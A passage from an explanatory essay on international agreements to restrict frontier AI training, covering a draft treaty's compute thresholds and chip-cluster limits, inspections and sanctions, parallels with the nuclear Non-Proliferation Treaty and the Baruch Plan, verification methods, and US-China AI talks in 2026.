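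The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could train a frontier model in a military laboratory without losing its certificate. The exemption probably makes the agreement easier to sign, but it leaves out the projects that rival states fear most.

### A single joint project

A single project would have no competitors, so its staff could pause a training run for months without losing their lead. Member states would have only one set of frontier weights to guard. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose sharing the benefits among the members and leaving companies free to build narrow models, such as one that only reads medical scans. They do not work out how countries would enforce the ban or whether governments would accept it.

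A similar idea failed for nuclear energy. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The country with the lead in AI would likewise have to decide when to hand over its models.

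Members could also learn from the project and then leave. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch supplier to a British, Dutch and German uranium company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and used them in its nuclear weapons programme. An engineer who left a joint AI project might only need to remember a better way to train models.

### The draft treaty's limits

The treaty's main limit is the Strict Threshold, 10^24 FLOP, "above which training runs are prohibited". It also sets two lower limits.

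| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no report or approval |
| above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) | report before starting, wait for written approval |
| above 10^23 FLOP, when training an existing model further (the Strict Post-training Threshold) | forbidden |
| above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | forbidden |

Marlowe's cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP after a little over nine hours. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times that much compute, and training the genome model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could make an exception for a model like Evo 2, for instance as medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto the exception.

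The treaty also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside declared facilities. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

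The treaty's limits on unmonitored chips and on training compute reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, assuming they run at full speed. At a more realistic 30% of full speed, they would take 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 6.7 years to reach 10^24. Secretly training a forbidden model would therefore require many more chips than the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored.

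Countries would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it to a declared facility and register its chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

### Approval, inspection and punishment

A company planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and inspectors from both countries would have to agree in writing before the run could start. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

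In effect, these rules would require a developer to get a licence from two governments before training a model. Inspectors could not take data away, but they would read the code, so American and Chinese officials could learn how companies in the other country train their models. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback of the plan, along with the loss of America's lead in AI and of useful new models.

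The treaty would also restrict research. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, as past trends suggest, a run at the Strict Threshold would match Marlowe's run after about five years. A single discovery could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Countries would therefore ban work on more efficient general models and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

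A discovery is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes supervising them conceivable but very intrusive. American courts would also closely scrutinize a ban on publishing such research.

Under the treaty, countries would respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Keeping chips in a few known places would make them easier to disable. Countries would presume that any unauthorised training run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. But a company's mistake in counting compute could then cause an international crisis, which a procedure for settling disputes is meant to prevent.

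The United States and China would be the hardest countries to punish. At first they would be the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. If one cheated, the other would have to act alone or leave the agreement.

### What made nuclear inspections work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 members. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament.

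The work of International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors depends on plutonium and enriched uranium being scarce. To detect missing material, they compare a plant's records with its stores and install cameras and seals. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea left it. The NPT is still widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states.

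AI chips are like enriched uranium in one useful way, because few factories can make them. But several differences make AI inspections harder:

- Uranium does not become more powerful each year, while better methods let the same chips train more capable models.
- A thief cannot copy plutonium, but anyone with a model's weights can make as many copies as they like.
- Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later. An operator can erase a chip's memory.
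- Companies and hospitals use AI chips for ordinary work every day, so finding a large cluster proves little about what its owner is doing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept the inspections it imposes on other members, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI treaty would need to allow inspections in the United States and China above all, so it would have more in common with the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged the locations of their weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections within a few years, despite deep distrust. However, counting missiles is easier than determining what a computer was used for in the past.

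### States that may and states that may not

India has long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to everyone else. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". The complaint has force because the five promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons more than half a century later.

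The draft AI treaty is fairer in one respect, because it holds American and Chinese companies to the same limits as everyone else. But American companies could keep using the frontier models they had already trained, while a newcomer could not train an equally capable one. An Indian university planning a training run of 10^23 FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips for any unsupervised work that might lead to superintelligence.

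Certification seems least open to this complaint because any country could qualify by meeting the standard, though the countries with the most AI expertise would probably write that standard. A joint project could share its benefits with poorer members, but they would depend on the project's managers for access. China might support wider participation in principle and still want a veto for itself, as it has in the UN Security Council.

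### Checking a state that may cheat

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret AI training or data centres and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. A government can study satellite images, energy use, customs records and payments, or talk to whistleblowers, without the other state's permission. It needs permission to inspect a data centre, a chip factory or a developer. Tracking a chip's location or making it automatically report its activity requires rules about the hardware.

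*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check large-scale AI work without exposing its secrets. It proposes combining security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as interviews. To cheat, a state would then have to defeat several independent checks. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and some has never been tested against a determined attempt to break it.

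Governments could start with the simplest methods, using the satellites, meters and inspectors they already have. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know where most large data centres are. Location checks for chips could follow within a few years. Remote checks of what a chip is doing are less mature, so the draft treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips until manufacturers develop tamper-resistant alternatives.

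How well these methods work depends on the size of run a treaty forbids. A secret copy of Marlowe's cluster would need as much power as a small city. But 1,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak could pass the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in 39 days. At 3 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 3 megawatts, so the site might look like an ordinary factory on a satellite image or an electricity bill. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips into China in 2024, enough for 140 such sites if the chips were as fast as H100s.

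A higher limit would be easier to verify but would allow more capable models. Anyone with 1,000 H100s would have to train for more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in American state laws, but a limit at that level would have allowed DeepSeek's V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Negotiators would have to decide whether to stop progress altogether or only the largest runs.

### Talks between the United States and China

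American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue about risks and benefits. China's statement the next day used almost the same wording but called it an AI dialogue, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Neither statement mentions limits on training.

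In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An incident channel would be useful only if governments knew about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to require major companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to share with each other. The United States has no such federal requirement, and the state laws might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the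 Brookings Institution expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

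Back in Washington, Trump, who had resisted new rules, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details about what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither government seems to have reported a separate November round of the AI dialogue.

The talks also took place three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship can currently support, VOA reports. He thinks China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze.

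Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for their treaty and suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble that first step. They may not lead to a treaty, though, since many governments warn each other about accidents without agreeing to limit the activity that causes them.

### The United Nations and the two governments' positions

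The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, warned the UN Security Council about AI's risks on 23 September 2026. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. It could therefore help enforce a treaty against a smaller country, but not against the United States or China, the leading AI powers.

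Trump has kept rejecting international control of AI. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. But he also said in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" and that people have to watch it. He may find it easier to accept an agreement between two leaders than a new international agency with its own inspectors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the government to seek wider agreements, but Congress has not passed it.

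China publicly favors a larger role for the United Nations. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports international rules and equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes using technology to contain other countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China has also sought foreign support by offering open-weight models.

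This position is compatible with safety standards and perhaps with certification, but much less with a treaty that forbids new frontier models while American companies keep the best existing ones. In return, China would probably ask for access to advanced chips, which American officials have spent four years trying to restrict. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
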